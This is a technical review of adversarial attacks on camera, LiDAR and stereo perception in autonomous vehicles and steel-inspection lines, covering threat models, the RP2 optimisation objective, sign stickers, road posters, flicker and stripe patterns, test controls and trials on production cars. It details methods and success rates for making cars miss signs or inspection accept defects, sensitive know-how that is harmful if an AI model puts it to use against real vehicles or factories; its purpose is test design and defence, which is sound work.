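# Manipulated visual cues and false sensor readings in autonomous vehicles and industrial quality control

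## How sensor readings become decisions, and what an attacker can change

Autonomous vehicles and automated inspection lines share a basic design. Sensors measure part of the physical world, a model turns the measurements into a judgement such as "stop sign ahead" or "scratch on the surface", and machinery acts on the judgement, usually before anyone has looked at it. Someone who can change what the sensors measure can change what the machinery does without breaking into the computer. Most research on this problem belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data.

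### Two chains from measurement to action

When a car approaches a stop sign, its front camera records many images a second, and software cleans up each image and aligns it with the readings of the other sensors. A neural network searches the image and returns a list of objects, each with a box, a label and a score. If all goes well, the list includes the stop sign. A tracking step links that entry to the entries from earlier images, so that the car keeps track of one sign instead of dozens of separate sightings. The planner works out a speed profile that ends at the stop line, and the controller turns the profile into braking. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the perception part of this chain into sensing, data processing, inference and output, after which throttle, steering and brakes carry out the plan.

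Each stage relies on the one before it, so an early error can affect braking, but it can also disappear at a later stage. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's term for a structured review), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced sensor attacks from 121 papers through the whole vehicle. They concluded that a false reading matters only if it survives the later stages and changes what the vehicle physically does. In their account, an altered traffic sign leads to a wrong detection, then a planning error and a broken traffic rule, provided the car has no map data to check the camera against. They assume a car built from separate modules. Some driving models instead use a single network to turn images into steering, and these may not produce the intermediate outputs that a tester would want to inspect.

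In steel inspection, lamps light a moving sheet at a fixed angle, a camera above records it strip by strip, and a model searches the images for scratches, pits and other flaws. A decision station then passes the sheet, diverts it or calls a person. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) describes the same chain for factories in general, but adds a quality control centre where staff use the results to make decisions about the process itself. A false judgement about one sheet can therefore affect how the line makes the next. Repeated false alarms may lead an engineer to slow the mill or adjust it needlessly, while repeated missed defects prompt no action.

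Any passer-by can touch the signs and other objects along a road, but a car captures many images of a sign from changing distances as it approaches. An inspection camera often takes only one image of a part, under light that the factory controls. Few people can reach the part, but those who can may also have access to the stored images, the settings and the training data.

The sensors measure different things. A camera records the brightness and colour of light, and software has to infer distance from the image. LiDAR times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar similarly uses reflected radio waves to measure range, speed and angle. It works in fog and rain but has coarser resolution than LiDAR. Satellite positioning (GPS and its equivalents) computes position from the arrival times of satellite signals. Process sensors in a factory mostly report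 one number at a time, such as temperature, pressure or sheet thickness. A monitoring system can compare each number with the value predicted by a model of the process, and raise an alarm if the difference, called the residual, is large.

Most vehicles combine readings from several sensors into one estimate, a process called sensor fusion, but the number and type of sensors vary a good deal. Gupta and Passerone list eight to eleven exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla's recent system, compared with 13 cameras, four LiDAR units and six radar units for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi. The two cars would check the same altered sign differently, so a test result from one can't be applied to the other without further work.

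### Scores and thresholds

A detector usually gives each candidate object a confidence score s, typically between 0 and 1, and the software keeps the candidate only if s reaches a threshold τ that engineers choose. If τ is too low, the car brakes for things that are not there, and if it is too high, the car misses real signs. An attacker can cause either error. A hiding attack makes a real object or sign go undetected, for instance by lowering its score below τ. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object or sign that does not exist, by raising a score above τ.

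The confidence score reflects how closely the data resemble what the model learned, whatever produced the data, so it should not be read as the probability that the object is real. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) illustrate this with a small simulation in *SoK*, another review. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene, added a matching cluster of artificial LiDAR points, and ran a detector on the result. The detector gave the fake pedestrian a confidence of 0.74 and a real car 0.43. They attribute the car's low score to its distance. They present the run as an attack on sensor fusion, but it is weak evidence for that because it is one illustrated result, produced entirely in software, with a detector that their own background section lists among those that work on LiDAR data alone.

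Factories use two kinds of model to inspect parts. A supervised defect detector learns from labelled images of both sound and defective parts. An anomaly detector learns from sound parts only and returns an anomaly score, which measures how far an image departs from those examples. The line flags the part if the score exceeds a threshold. Many papers call this second kind "unsupervised", but Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, prefer "one-class" because someone still has to certify the training parts as sound. The supervised detector needs defective examples, which are scarce in a good factory, and it may miss types of flaw that were not in its training data. The anomaly detector can in principle flag a new type of flaw, but it can also flag a harmless change, such as a new shade of coating.

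Either model can make two kinds of error. An escape is a defective part that inspection accepts, and a false reject is a good part that it rejects. Escapes usually cost far more, so Baitieva and colleagues set the threshold to let only 2% of defective parts through, then report the share of good parts that the model passes. On a dataset of one industrial component with more than 20 types of real defect, the anomaly detector PatchCore reached 88.0% on the usual academic measure, the chance that a random defective part scores higher than a random good one. At the 2% setting, it passed only 16.5% of the good parts, and the other 83.5% would go to a human inspector or be scrapped.

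Training on labelled defects helped less than one might expect. Two supervised models trained with 1,000 images of defective parts from the same dataset passed only 21.3% and 12.5% of the good parts at that setting. A factory can't accept so many false rejects, and the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. But a higher threshold also makes an attack easier, because the attacker needs to lower a defective part's score by less to get it through.

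### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Formally, let f be the model and x an input that it handles correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the limit that the attacker accepts. A targeted attack has the stricter requirement that f(x + δ) = t, where t is an output the attacker has picked in advance, such as "speed limit 80". For an anomaly detector with score a and threshold τ, the attacker starts from a defective part with a(x) > τ and wants a(x + δ) ≤ τ. The bound is necessary because without it the attacker could replace the picture of the sign with a picture of an empty road, and the model would be correct to report an empty road.

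On a real road, an attacker usually has to alter the scene rather than the pixels of the image, so the alteration must survive printing and changes in distance, angle and light. The usual tool is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern that covers part of the scene and is optimised to mislead a vision model. The patch is limited in area, but the attacker can change the appearance of that area by any amount. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker fixes the pattern in advance, while the moving car's view of it keeps changing. Attackers deal with this through "expectation over transformation", in which they simulate many views and keep the pattern that works best on average across them.

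Other attacks need no altered object. In spoofing, an attacker sends a sensor a false signal that it registers as a real measurement, such as a laser pulse timed to look like an echo or a forged satellite signal. Attackers can also act before the system goes into service. Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the trained model makes errors. In one form, the model learns to produce an output chosen by the attacker when it detects a particular mark, called a backdoor trigger. The model behaves normally on parts without the mark, so ordinary acceptance tests tend to miss the backdoor.

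Attacks on machine learning targeted security software before they targeted cars. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Researchers also built evasion attacks, which alter the input of a finished model, against detectors of malware and malicious PDF files. Images proved convenient to attack because pixel values vary continuously. An attacker can use standard optimisation methods to find an effective alteration by following the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input change the output fastest.

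Glare, dirt and failing hardware can cause the same wrong outputs as an attack, so a tester has to distinguish between them. Weather and wear produce disturbances without regard to the model, and most are harmless to it, whereas an attacker searches for the rare harmful one. A system that tolerates a thousand random smudges may still fail on one that somebody designed, so good results in rain and dirt are not evidence of resistance to attack. Gupta and Passerone therefore treat weather, light and obstruction as conditions that can strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks. One experiment they describe is a borderline case because it used natural light deliberately. Researchers aimed sunlight at a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror, and the classifier read the sign as 80.

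Ordinary disturbances can cause enough errors that a careless test would mistake them for the effect of an attack. When Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and shifts of colour and perspective to inspection images, PatchCore fell from 91.6% to 74.4% on the academic measure. Another detector, RD4AD, fell from 90.7% to 48.6%, which is about chance level. Real changes of light, camera angle and background in photographs of aircraft engine blades lowered RD4AD's score less, from 80.7% to 77.0%, so the synthetic disturbances may have been harsher than those on a real production line. A claim that a mark defeats an inspection model means little unless the tester also shows how often the model fails on the same parts with no mark and with a harmless mark of the same size.

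### Writing down what a test must cover

A claim that a system is "resistant to adversarial attack" can be tested only if it specifies the attacker. Five properties are enough to define one: access, knowledge, goal, cost and persistence.

An attacker's access is considered first because it rules out the most attacks. Gupta and Passerone distinguish physical access to objects or exposed sensors, remote access to signals and messages, and privileged access to stored data, models and settings, without assuming that one attacker has all three. NIST divides privileged access further into control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and the source code. NIST also lists the ability to submit queries and see the answers, which deserves more attention in factories than it may seem to, because a supplier who learns which of their batches were returned has a slow form of query access.

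Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker designs the input with full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the model's internals, although they may be able to query it. In a black-box transfer attack, they design the input on a substitute model and then try it on the real target. Grey-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the learned parameters. NIST defends white-box tests as a way to examine a system against the worst case, even though few roadside attackers have a copy of a carmaker's network. The same reasoning applies to defences. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must overcome, and a defence that has faced only attacks designed before it existed has been tested only weakly.

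A description of the attacker's goal should include both the model error and its physical outcome. The model might miss a sign, detect an obstacle that isn't there, assign the wrong label, or draw a box that drifts away from its object. As a result, a car fails to stop or defective steel is shipped. Some attackers want disruption instead, since enough false rejects will halt a production line.

An attacker needs equipment and skill, and risks getting caught. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack cameras as low, since a printed pattern and a line of sight may be enough. They rate it as medium for LiDAR and medium to high for radar. These ratings are their judgements and aren't based on measured prices or hours, but the order seems plausible.

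Persistence is how long the false input must last and how often it must work. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as low if it works for a single frame, medium if it affects several frames unreliably, and high if it works in every frame. They cap an attack at medium when it succeeds in under 90% of frames. Later stages can partly make up for the frames in which an attack fails, because a tracker that carries real objects from frame to frame can also carry false ones.

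Reported attack success rates often mislead. The rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 80% of the 60 frames a car records on its approach. The detector still detects the sign in the other 12. Whether the car stops depends on the tracker and the planner, so it can't be predicted from the 80% figure alone. Testers should therefore state whether they count success per frame, per object or per vehicle action.

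### Where the evidence is thick and where it is thin

Khan and colleagues provide the best available overview of what researchers have tried on road vehicles. From 124 candidate papers, they selected 48 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and 2025. They list 17 studies of cameras, 17 of LiDAR, seven of radar and seven of systems that fuse several sensors.

The studies are distributed even more unevenly by stage of attack. Of the 48 studies, 41 interfere with the input, before the sensor data is processed. Seven target the processing, for instance by slowing the object tracker or poisoning the training data, and six target the fusion step. (The numbers add up to more than 48 because some studies attack more than one stage.) Even studies of fused systems often manipulate only one sensor's input in the hope of misleading the combined estimate. Khan and colleagues cite only four that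 attack several sensors in a coordinated way. Sixteen of the 48 papers recommend fusion as a defence, but according to the review, they offer no empirical evidence that it would stop the attack they demonstrated.

Physical testing is the other gap. The review counts only 15 papers with real-world tests, and fewer still that vary the weather and light. That figure is approximate, since the review's study-by-study table seems to mark physical conditions for more than 15 papers. The count probably depends on how strictly one defines "real-world". Nobody disputes that the research relies heavily on a few recorded datasets and simulators. The reasons are mostly practical. A road test requires a closed track, a safety driver and an expensive instrumented car, and the common simulators do not model the physics of a laser or a saturated camera well enough to replace a road test.

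Studies of black-box attacks mostly target cameras, while most LiDAR and radar studies assume the attacker has full knowledge of the target. The review found no studies of attacks that slowly degrade perception over weeks or months, although a vehicle has to work for years.

The published attacks are therefore a good starting library for testing single cameras and single LiDAR units, but a poor one for testing whole vehicles in bad weather. The counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and studies of failed attacks are harder to publish. The counts therefore don't show how often such attacks happen on public roads, or how often an attack would work on a given car. An empty cell in the map is a reason to include that item in one's own tests.

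### Two threat statements

A roadside attacker can put printed material on or near one stop sign and shine light at it from the verge, but cannot touch the car or its software. They want the car to fail to stop. They do not know which model the car runs, so they design the pattern on a publicly available substitute. They have a small budget and a few minutes at the site, and they strongly want to avoid being seen. The alteration stays in place until someone removes it, so many vehicles encounter it, and it has to work on each approach as distance and light change. The test counts an approach as a success for the attacker if the car fails to stop at the line, and compares the success rate with the rates of failure to stop at the untouched sign and at the sign with a harmless sticker of equal size.

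A supplier or an insider at the steel plant can mark or treat a sheet before it reaches the camera. They may also be able to alter stored training images, the rejection threshold or the thickness gauge readings, and the test plan specifies which. They know the type of inspection model and learn what it rejects from each returned batch. They want the line to accept defective sheets, known as escapes, in every delivery without a rise in false rejects that would make the engineers look closer, and they can spend months on this. The test counts each defective sheet accepted at the production threshold as a success, and compares the escape rate with the rate for the same kinds of defect without manipulation.

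## Testing cameras against altered signs, markings and light

A pattern that defeats a vision model on one stored image often does nothing once somebody prints it and sticks it to a sign. The optimiser fitted the pattern to one exact grid of pixels, which a camera on the road never records again. The sign covers a quarter as many pixels at twice the distance, so fine detail blurs together. The printer shifts the colours, sunlight washes them out, and the camera's software sharpens and compresses the image. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Seeing isn't Believing* that surroundings matter too, since detectors often still recognise a weakly altered stop sign outdoors on a pole, where stop signs normally are.

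*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) tested three attack methods by printing altered stop signs and photographing them from several distances. Most of the alterations stopped working, and the failure rate rose with distance. A smaller experiment showed that viewing angle also mattered. The paper concluded that the attacks might pose little danger to autonomous vehicles in many real circumstances. That conclusion was fair for the methods tested, but an attacker can also optimise one pattern for many views at once.

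### Optimising over many views

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, wrote down an objective of this kind for road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, searches for the pattern δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS(δ) + E_{x∼X} [ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y* ) ].

The last term, the expected loss, expresses expectation over transformation as a formula. An image of the sign, x, is drawn from a collection X that covers different distances, angles and lighting. The model is f, and y* is the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45". The loss J is large when the model's output is far from y*, and E is the average over X. T scales and tilts the pattern to fit each image, as a real sticker would scale and tilt with its sign. In practice, the program draws a batch of images, averages their losses and adjusts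 δ to lower the average.

M is a mask, a grid of ones where the sticker goes and zeros elsewhere. It stops the optimiser from changing the background, which the attacker doesn't control, and can give the alteration the outline of ordinary graffiti. The term λ‖M·δ‖ₚ penalises large changes. A higher weight λ makes the pattern subtler but usually less effective.

NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

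NPS(δ) = Σ_{c∈R(δ)} Π_{p∈P} |c − p|,

where R(δ) is the set of colours in the pattern and P the set of printable colours. If c matches any printable colour, one factor in the product is zero and c adds nothing. A colour with no close match in P adds a penalty. Zhao and colleagues handled the same problem more simply, by limiting how saturated the colours could be, because printers reproduce muted colours more faithfully.

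The choice of X determines which changes the pattern can withstand. Eykholt and colleagues mixed real photographs with computed changes in crop, brightness and shape, since computed changes alone may miss physical effects. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) added blur and loss of resolution, which a camera in a moving car produces all the time. Testers attacking their own model should build X from the vehicle's own camera. Otherwise, a failed attack may show only that the simulated views were wrong. A low average loss can also hide views in which the pattern has no effect, so testers should break down the results by distance and angle.

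### Stickers and posters on signs

Eykholt and colleagues built two sign classifiers and attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. In stationary tests, they photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, at various angles and from 5 to 40 feet away. The first classifier labeled an altered sign printed as a poster "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. It gave the same label to a real stop sign with black and white stickers, from all 15 positions with one sticker design and from 10 with another that imitated graffiti. The second classifier labeled a stop sign with stickers "speed limit 80" from 12 positions.

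They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The first classifier read the untouched sign correctly in every sampled frame, but gave the attacker's label in 100% of the sampled frames with the poster and 84.8% with the stickers. The other classifier gave the attacker's label in 87.5% of the sampled frames with its stickers.

These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because the researchers cropped each image by hand before classifying it. With a looser, partly random crop, the stickers produced the intended label in an average of 70% of cases on one classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively, and any wrong label would be enough to make a car miss the stop sign.

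A car's detector also has to find the sign in the whole scene, a step that the hand-cropping skipped. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised that objection. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper's experiments showed that signs made to fool classifiers did not fool the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN in their standard configuration.

Zhao and colleagues therefore attacked detectors directly. Their method, usually called SIB after the paper's title, disturbs both the network's final output and the features computed in its inner layers, and it trains the attack pattern against realistic backgrounds. They claimed that it succeeded in up to 92.4% of frames at distances from 1 to 25 m and angles up to 60° to either side. For outdoor settings in general, they claimed lower rates of over 60% for YOLO v3 and over 78% for Faster R-CNN.

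Success rates by distance are more useful than the best rate. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m but in 70% at 10 to 15 m, since the sign covers more pixels as the car gets closer. Their appearing attack, a poster that the detector classified as a stop sign, had a success rate above 98% at 5 to 10 m on a cloudy day and weakened with distance. They cite a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h on a dry road, excluding reaction time. A car at that speed would therefore fail to stop at a sign that stayed hidden until 12 m, even though the detector eventually found it.

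Jia and colleagues extended the tests to night, to 30 m and to a newer detector, YOLO v5. Their method, FTE, has four goals: hiding a sign, making one appear, causing any wrong label, and causing a chosen wrong label. They recorded more than 1,000 video clips with over 100,000 frames, mostly of a 40 km/h speed-limit sign. The table gives their per-frame success rates from a sunny-day drive at 20 to 30 km/h, then the rates for the same patterns on detectors not used in the optimisation.

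| Goal | Frames in the drive | YOLO v5, drive | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the sign | 824 | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Make a sign appear | 630 | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Any wrong label | 525 | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Chosen wrong label | 645 | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

Attacks that hide a sign transfer to unfamiliar detection models far better than attacks that make the detector report a chosen label. A roadside attacker who doesn't know which model a car uses is therefore more likely to make a sign vanish than to make a 40 read as a 60. The rows in the table are not strictly comparable, though, because Jia and colleagues counted every frame for two of the attacks, but for the two labelling attacks they counted only frames in which the detector read the untouched sign correctly.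 The frames also come from continuous video, so 824 frames are equivalent to far fewer than 824 independent trials.

Results varied widely with test conditions. The hiding rate fell to 50% in some positions on a cloudy day and below 70% in some at night, when reflections covered the pattern. The success rate of attacks aimed at any wrong label fell below 20% at 25 to 30 m on a cloudy day when the camera viewed the sign obliquely. Raising the sign from 1.5 m to 5.5 m increased the success rate of the chosen-label attack from 3% to 57% at 25 to 30 m, but reduced it sharply within 10 m. Based on this evidence, test plans should include mounting height as a variable, which few do.

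An attacker can fool a traffic sign classifier without touching a sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) introduced altered adverts and logos that a classifier reads as traffic signs, with claimed success above 95% in both physical and digital settings. The newer version of this idea uses text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) guide such a model with a score for how well the picture matches a text, to produce images that look harmless to people but that a sign recogniser classifies as traffic signs. They report average success of 83.3% across different angles, distances, lighting and sign types.

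Ma and colleagues argue that older methods, which adjust individual pixels, fit the substitute model too closely to transfer well to other systems. They claim a 97% success rate against two commercial sign-recognition systems, although *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that earlier academic attacks did not generalise across commercial systems. Generated pictures can differ in style from one attempt to the next, so a test library with a few well-known stickers no longer represents what an attacker can print.

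### Patterns on the road surface

A lane-centring system steers by the position of the lane markings, so a misleading mark can move the car sideways without any false object appearing. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack by Sato and colleagues in which a patch on the road imitated dirt and natural wear. The lane detector's estimate shifted left, and the car steered left. Gupta and Passerone report no trial counts or figure for the drift, so testers can use their account to check for the mechanism but not to compare rates. The quantities to measure are how far and how quickly the car leaves the centre of its lane.

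Posters on the road can also make a detector report obstacles that aren't there. In November 2025, Wang, He and colleagues described AdvRoad in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*. AdvRoad generates posters that look like asphalt but make a camera-based 3D detector report a vehicle. To train the image generator, they used a second network that penalised posters that differed visibly from more than 2,000 aerial photographs of real road surfaces, and the detector's own loss, which rewarded posters that the detector mistook for a vehicle. They then tuned each poster to the scene where it would lie.

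In the digital test, Wang and colleagues rendered 2 by 4 m posters into 1,000 recorded frames, with two placements per frame, 7 to 10 m from the car. They counted a success when the detector reported an object within 2 m of the poster's centre with a confidence above 0.1, a generous criterion. Success rates ranged from 37.3% to 62.6% across six detectors. When the false object had to be within half a metre, the highest rate was 28.8%. Tuning the posters to the scene accounted for much of the effect. On the detector with the 62.6% result, posters straight from the generator, without that tuning, succeeded only 23.4% of the time, so an attacker who can't photograph the site and run the target model would do much worse.

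For the physical test, they trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster on cheap banner fabric. The poster produced a false object in 170 of 344 cases in sunlight (49.4%), 78 of 276 in shade (28.3%) and 57 of 292 indoors (19.5%). Wrinkles and partial covering lowered the rate less than shade did, to 40.2% and 43.8%. Shade alone cut the success rate by more than a third, so a test on an overcast afternoon could badly underestimate the risk. The published breakdown of the printed trials includes no plain or random poster, so these rates don't separate the effect of the pattern from that of a large piece of fabric on the ground.

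### Projected light, infrared and flicker

Light leaves no trace on a sign, so an inspector who visits afterwards finds nothing wrong. Gupta and Passerone describe electronic displays that show fake pedestrians, vehicles or speed limits, which may make a car brake hard or speed up. They also describe work by Tsuruoka and colleagues on retroreflective patches, which look ordinary by day but disrupt sign recognition at night by reflecting headlight beams back towards the car. A daytime test would miss the patches, as would a night test that lit the sign from the verge with a separate lamp.

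Some ordinary cameras register near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, so a beam that people can't see may leave a bright spot or a tint in the image. Khan and colleagues simulated their infrared and LiDAR attack, so their work doesn't establish how well a real beam would affect a real camera. A tester can measure the camera's response with an infrared source and a plain grey target before trying a full attack.

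Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, which an attacker can also manipulate. According to Lebanon24's *ثغرات في الكاميرات الحرارية قد تضلّل الطائرات المسيّرة والمركبات الذاتية*, a news report in Arabic, researchers at the University of Florida found that heat sources in the surroundings could hide a person from a thermal camera or make a nonexistent obstacle appear. They traced this to the camera's image equalisation, calibration and lens behaviour. All three affect the image before it reaches a detector, so a test that feeds stored thermal images to the detector would miss the fault. The report gives no success rates.

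Flicker attacks exploit the rolling shutter of many cameras, which record an image row by row. If a lamp lighting a sign changes colour or brightness faster than the eye can follow, a person sees steady light, but the camera records different rows under different light, so the sign appears striped in the image. Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, an attack in which Guo and colleagues used light-emitting diodes to produce stripes that made a recogniser misread traffic signs. The attack reportedly fooled the recogniser consistently and stayed invisible to people.

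The stripes' position depends on the timing between lamp and camera, so the stripes would drift from frame to frame unless that timing is controlled. Testers should therefore record long sequences. They should also use the same camera model as the vehicle, because a model with different row timing would produce different stripes, and one that exposes all rows at once would produce none.

### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

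A stereo camera estimates distance by comparing images from two lenses a short way apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If B is the distance between the lenses, f the focal length in pixels and d the shift in pixels, called the disparity, the distance to the object is

Z = f·B / d.

The software finds d by sliding a small piece of one image across the other until it fits. Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write this as a search for the disparity with the lowest matching cost C(x, d) at pixel x. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

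C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for every whole number n,

and the software has several equally good matches to choose from. Suppose that B is 0.3 m, f is 1,000 pixels and an obstacle stands 10 m away. The correct disparity is 30 pixels. If the obstacle carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, disparities of 20 and 40 fit just as well, and the camera may report 15 m or 7.5 m.

The University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (22 September 2026) describes tests of this weakness on several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made the perception system place part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They tested in simulation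 and with a real vehicle at a controlled site. The release gives neither the number of trials nor the size of the error, and the team will present the full study in November 2026. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same mistake without an attacker, so ordinary driving tests should include them.

Repeating a pattern isn't always enough to mislead a depth system. When Xing and colleagues repeated a pattern inside a patch, the stereo model they tested estimated 7.1 m for a true distance of 7 m. They had to optimise the structure of the patch, including the intervals within it, before it misled two learned stereo models and a commercial depth camera. This is compatible with the Florida team's finding, since that team used different systems and a projected pattern. But a striped board isn't enough as the only test, because a system that reads it correctly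 may still fail on an optimised patch.

Patterns that cover an object's full surface can also mislead cameras, and from more directions. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) proposes a texture that wraps around a whole object and makes the object's estimated depth merge with the background. In tests with a complete driving stack, the texture caused the system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

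A second camera is also weak protection against damage to the first. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested a commercial stereo camera with one scratched lens and one clean one. Light streaked across the image from the scratched lens, and in that region the camera measured a continuous surface about 2 m away when the true surface was 21 m away. The attacker has to touch the car, which the roadside attacker in the earlier threat statement can't do. Inspecting the lenses before each test run would catch the scratch and keep testers from blaming a roadside pattern for an error caused by the lens.

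### Choosing the setting, the conditions and the controls

Simulation lets a tester try thousands of combinations of distance, angle and light, which makes it a good way to look for weak spots. It can only show effects that it models, so it is a poor guide to printed colours, lens streaks or rolling shutters. Recorded data has real images, but the car's path is fixed. If a road patch would have made the car drift left, the next recorded frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane, so the error can't build up as it would on a road. Tests of lane detection therefore need a track or a simulator that responds to steering.

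Track tests need correct measurements to compare the results with, and these can be difficult to obtain. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove an unmanned ground vehicle towards two patches and stopped 2 m away, collecting about 144 image pairs per test. The vehicle had no LiDAR, so they calculated the reference depth by matching images, using uniquely coloured markings to keep the matches reliable. This is workable, but a surveyed distance or a separate LiDAR gives a reference that doesn't depend on the method under test.

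Testers can sensibly start by searching in simulation for patterns that cause errors, then check the worst ones on recorded images from the vehicle's own camera. They can then test the patterns that still cause errors on the track, along with a few that did not, to see whether the earlier stages predicted the track results.

Test distances should be based on the car's stopping distance. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the 20 m that Zhao and colleagues cite for 60 km/h becomes about 56 m at 100 km/h, with reaction time excluded from both figures. SIB and FTE report results only to 25 and 30 m, which covers town driving reasonably well but hardly applies to motorways. None of the three sign studies reports separate results for rain or fog. A first test plan could cover sun, shade, dusk and night with the car's own headlights, then add a wet road and rain, with at least one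 run past the unaltered object in each condition.

The untouched run is the basic control. Eykholt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. Without this condition, a sign that the classifier can't read at 30 m even when clean would count as a successful attack. But a clean run can't rule out that a sticker caused the error simply by covering part of the sign, which is why the roadside threat statement includes a harmless sticker of equal size. Zhao and colleagues covered 20% to 25% of the stop sign's area, which might be enough to cause an error by itself. The other manipulations need controls that brighten or mark the scene as much as the attack does.

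| Manipulation | Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Same size, place, material and average colour, with the pattern shuffled | The sticker merely covers the sign |
| Poster on the road | Random poster, and separately a photograph of a real car | The detector reacts to any large mark, or to any picture of a car |
| Patch near lane markings | Ordinary repair or dirt of the same area | Any blemish moves the lane estimate |
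| Projected pattern | Even light of the same total brightness | Glare washes out the object |
| Flickering lamp | The same lamp, steady at the same average brightness | The extra light causes the error |
| Repeated stripes | Irregular stripes of the same contrast | Any strong texture upsets the depth estimate |

Wang and colleagues' digital results show how much a control can change how a success rate is interpreted. On one version of the detector BEVDet, their optimised poster created a false vehicle in 62.6% of placements, compared with 8.0% for a random poster and 30.4% for a photograph of a real car. On a version of BEVDet4D, which also uses earlier frames, the optimised poster reached 49.1%, only four percentage points above the photograph's 45.1%. Anyone with a large photograph of a car could cause nearly as many false detections against this detector, and a defence that looks for adversarial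 patterns would not fix that weakness.

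## Checking whether a fooled model means a fooled vehicle

Most of the sign attacks described so far fooled detectors that researchers ran on their own recordings. A production car has a different detector, and further software determines when to accept a detected sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* was the first large test of whether the attacks still work on production cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine and Drexel University, presented it in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

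### Four production cars

The researchers tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which one they left out, and they call the tested cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, so there were five sign-recognition functions to attack.

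Wang, Xie and colleagues used three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and designed each on two substitute models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. Testing the six resulting patterns against five functions gave 30 combinations. None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. In the original test settings, the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the published ones or more often (60.5% compared with 63.5% for RP2, 84.5% with 60.5% for SIB, and 98.7% with 98.8% for FTE). Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

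The tests took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. A driver started about 50 m from the sign, too far away for the car to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph, the speed limit there. Each combination was tested three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before the car passes a stop sign or as it passes a speed limit sign. Speed limits are judged at the moment of passing because C2, C3 and C4 show a new limit only once half the car is past the sign. All the cars displayed the untouched signs in every run.

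Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. Both successes were against C2's stop-sign function, one with RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB designed on YOLO v5. C2 still displayed the speed limit sign under every attack. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the best transfer rate in the original papers, 89.8%, but never succeeded on these cars, while RP2 succeeded in one combination despite having the worst rate, 18.9%.

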